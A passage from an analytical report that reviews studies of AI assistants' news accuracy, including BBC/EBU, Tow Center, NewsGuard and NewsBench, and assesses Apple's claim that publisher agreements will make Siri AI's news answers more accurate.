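The BBC published its first test in February 2025. Greenberg writes in *AI Chatbots Fail to Accurately Represent News, BBC Finds* that the BBC put 100 news questions to each of four assistants: ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. It gave them full access to its news and told them to use BBC sources where possible. Even so, 51 per cent of the answers had significant problems. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that almost a fifth of the answers that cited the BBC introduced factual errors.

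The BBC then worked with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, on a larger study of the same four assistants, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 shared questions to the free version of each assistant. Their journalists judged 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of them. The most common problems were with sourcing (31 per cent of answers), accuracy (20 per cent) and context (14 per cent).

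| Assistant | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The assistants differed far more in sourcing than in accuracy. Each had significant accuracy problems in 18 to 22 per cent of its answers, so the quality of an assistant's sourcing was a poor guide to its accuracy.

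The study has real examples of most of the failures in the Eastmoor table:

- Latest version: Copilot named Francis as the current pope and, in the same answer, gave the date of his death.
- Latest version: Copilot also said that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006.
- Exact quotation: Perplexity quoted a union leader as objecting to "drastic pay reductions", when the words in the BBC's report were "savage pay cuts".
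- Exact quotation: ChatGPT credited President Zelensky with a remark by Ukraine's economy minister, although its source named the right speaker.
- Faithfulness: Gemini wrote that US tariffs applied to "fentanyl-related items", when its source said they were a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking.

Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12 per cent had significant problems with them.

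The assistants did worse on stories that had changed quickly. Significant problems other than sourcing appeared in 47 per cent of their answers about how many people had died in that year's earthquake in Myanmar, compared with 9 per cent of their answers about how many countries were hosting the 2026 World Cup.

The journalists knew the subjects well, but they may have been stricter because they were judging how AI companies treated their own employers' work. The questions also asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's material, which few members of the public would do.

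The third study, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025), tested how well AI search tools find sources, not how well they answer news questions. Researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave eight tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original in the first three results. Across 1,600 queries, the tools often guessed when they couldn't find the article, and some invented links or cited copies on other sites. The Decoder reports that more than half the time, Grok 3 and Gemini gave web addresses that did not exist.

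### Have error rates fallen?

The BBC took part in both rounds of its research, so its results allow the most direct comparison. The figures below cover only the BBC's share of the answers, 362 in the first round and 237 in the second.

| Significant problem | December 2024 | May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Confusing opinion with fact | 12% | 3% |

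The overall drop is too large to be chance. The drop of six percentage points in accuracy problems could be chance, since the margin of error for samples of this size is about seven points. The BBC used paid versions of three of the assistants in the first round and free versions in the second, which could have hidden some of the improvement.

NewsGuard found that chatbots got worse over a similar period. In its 2025 audit, they responded to every prompt about false claims in the news and got 35 per cent wrong. A year earlier, they had often declined to answer. An assistant that stops saying "I don't know" becomes more useful, but it will also make more mistakes unless its knowledge or search improves to match.

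Suzgun and colleagues note that the best systems scored about 60 per cent on an earlier test of current news in 2022 and just over 80 per cent by 2024, compared with 95 per cent in their own 2026 results. The tests used different questions, but the improvement is large enough that simple factual errors have almost certainly become less common.

It is less clear that whole answers have improved as much. Nobody appears to have repeated the broadcasters' study in 2026, although the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. The NewsBench figures can't replace a repeat of that study, because Wilde and colleagues counted any false claim, while the broadcasters' journalists counted significant problems.

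### What Apple's own evaluations measured

Apple published test results for its new models in June. Its in-house graders assess responses for "Instruction Following, Truthfulness, and Presentation", but Apple does not define truthfulness or explain how the graders check it.

The main results compare two Apple models. For general text tasks, graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud, which may be the model that writes Siri AI's news answers, on 64.7 per cent of prompts and its 2025 predecessor on 8.7 per cent. They had no preference on the other 27 per cent or so. Apple also had graders score responses one at a time. It reports that overall satisfaction rose by roughly 36 per cent and instruction following by 21 per cent, but it gives no separate figure for truthfulness.

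These results are weak evidence about news answers. A grader may prefer the clearer of two answers when both contain the same mistake. A 36 per cent improvement is also hard to interpret without a starting point, since it could be a rise from 50 to 68 on a 100-point scale or from 70 to 95. Apple doesn't mention news questions. It also doesn't say that the models could search the web, so the tests may not have included the step at which an assistant can pick up an old version of a story.

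Apple also tests finished features, and it published results for Siri's new voices and for dictation. It could do this for news answers by asking Siri AI the same questions with and without partners' reporting and having independent journalists judge both sets of answers.

### Apple's argument, step by step

Apple does not spell out why the agreements should make answers more accurate, but the claim seems to depend on this chain:

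1. The agreements give Siri AI access to good reporting.
2. Siri AI finds the right report for each question.
3. Its answer keeps to that report.
4. Its answers therefore become more accurate.

When Suzgun and colleagues switched off web search, accuracy on the US and Canadian questions fell by 31 to 46 percentage points. But Siri AI could already search the web, so the agreements can add only what it was missing, which may be very little for major events. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC in the February test, yet it correctly answered 90 per cent of questions written from BBC articles, because other outlets had reported the same facts. Partners' reporting should help more with exclusive, paywalled and local stories. The researchers found that search failures clustered around local details and little-known names, so an agreement that covers The Detroit News might improve answers about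 Detroit more than CNN's agreement improves answers about Washington.

The evidence also supports Apple's focus on sources. The six chatbots gave 1,497 wrong answers out of 12,600. In 1,071 of these (72 per cent), the chatbot had either found nothing useful or found a page on the same subject with different details. If better sources had prevented all 1,071 errors, accuracy would have risen from 88.1 to 96.6 per cent. That is an upper limit for those chatbots on multiple-choice questions. The 1,071 figure is approximate because the researchers had language models classify the errors, and all three models agreed in only 55 per cent of cases.

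The Tow Center's researchers concluded that licensing deals provided "no guarantee of accurate citation". Hearst, now one of Apple's partners, had an agreement with OpenAI at the time, but The Decoder reports that ChatGPT correctly identified only one of ten articles from Hearst's San Francisco Chronicle. Ten articles is a small sample, and ChatGPT has changed a lot since, but the result shows that a company can have permission to use an article and still fail to find it. In Scire's test of Siri AI, none of the seven links opened on a named partner's site, though that sample was even smaller.

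Test results differ on how accurately assistants report a source once they have found it. In the February test, chatbots found a suitable page but then overrode the evidence, misread it, or confused its names, dates or qualifications in only 289 cases, about 2 per cent of all answers. In the BBC's first test, almost a fifth of the answers that cited the BBC introduced factual errors. Part of the difference is probably progress, since the tests were more than a year apart. The task also matters, because picking one figure from five is easier than writing several sentences in which every name, date and quotation has to be right. Siri AI has to write such sentences, so its error rate is probably higher than 2 per cent.

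NewsBench provides the strongest evidence against a simple link between good sources and accurate answers. Claude had the highest source-quality score, but 41 per cent of its answers contained at least one false claim. ChatGPT had a lower source-quality score and the fewest errors. Wilde and colleagues conclude that sourcing and factual accuracy "are not aligned". But they compared four assistants, whereas Apple's claim is about one assistant before and after it gains better sources. Claude might have made more mistakes with worse sources. The source-quality score also depends only on the type of source and whether a state controls it, not on whether a page supports the claim beside it.

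Apple's argument is therefore plausible. Partners' reporting probably makes some answers more accurate, especially about local and exclusive stories, but the size of the improvement is unknown and could be too small for most users to notice.

### Disputes over which publishers Siri AI uses

The inclusion of Newsmax, a right-wing American cable channel, has drawn the sharpest criticism. Shalev (2026), in *Apple Puts Newsmax Inside Siri After Trump's FTC Warning*, notes that Newsmax agreed to pay $107 million to settle lawsuits over its coverage of the 2020 election. Shalev adds that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, had warned Apple in writing against suppressing right-wing news. He sent the warning nine months before Apple's announcement.

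The timing does not show that the warning influenced Apple, which has not explained how it chose any of its partners. A politically broad list can also be reasonably defended, because an assistant that drew on only one side could not easily explain the other side's views. Apple's partners include The Guardian, on the British left, and The Telegraph, on the right. But a broad list does not make each source on it reliable. If two partners contradict each other about a fact, Siri AI has to prefer one, report the disagreement or look for better evidence, and Apple has not said which it does. A simple source score might not help, because under the one in NewsBench, both Newsmax and the Associated Press would presumably count as journalism outside state control.

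Other critics might point out that Apple does not name The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal or Reuters as partners. They may be among the "many more" partners it mentions, and Siri AI can use openly available pages without an agreement. For a major event, the Associated Press will usually have the same basic facts as Reuters. The absence would matter more for an investigation by The New York Times, because Siri AI might have to rely on another outlet's summary.

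The shortage of partners that publish in other languages could be a bigger problem. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, a shorter account of the February test, reports that nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English, although only one of the six BBC services was in English. A partner list dominated by English-language publishers could also lead Siri AI to cite mostly English sites when someone asks about local news in Japanese or Portuguese. The effect on accuracy may vary by language. In the February test, French scores were close to English ones, while Hindi scores were about ten points lower. Apple plans to add regional publishers, which is the obvious remedy.

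The last objection is that established publishers can be slow. In *Apple’s Siri news fix has a big Gen Z problem*, published by Tom's Guide before the agreements, Amanda Caswell warns that Siri could give accurate answers that "still feel a day behind the conversation". Eyewitness videos, podcasts and independent newsletters sometimes have a story first. Caswell cites a Reuters Institute survey in which 30 per cent of people called social media and video platforms their main source of news, up from 22 per cent five years earlier.

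Caswell also gives the main reply, that established publishers have editors, issue corrections and take the blame for mistakes. The first account of an event is often wrong, so an assistant that relies on newsroom confirmation may be slower but more accurate. The agreements also don't appear to limit Siri AI to its partners, since Scire's test produced links to several other sites. As a compromise, Caswell proposes that Siri start with what reporters have verified, clearly identify what remains unconfirmed, and acknowledge credible accounts from elsewhere. In the Eastmoor case, a good answer at 8:30 a.m. would have been that police had counted 12 dead but the number might change.
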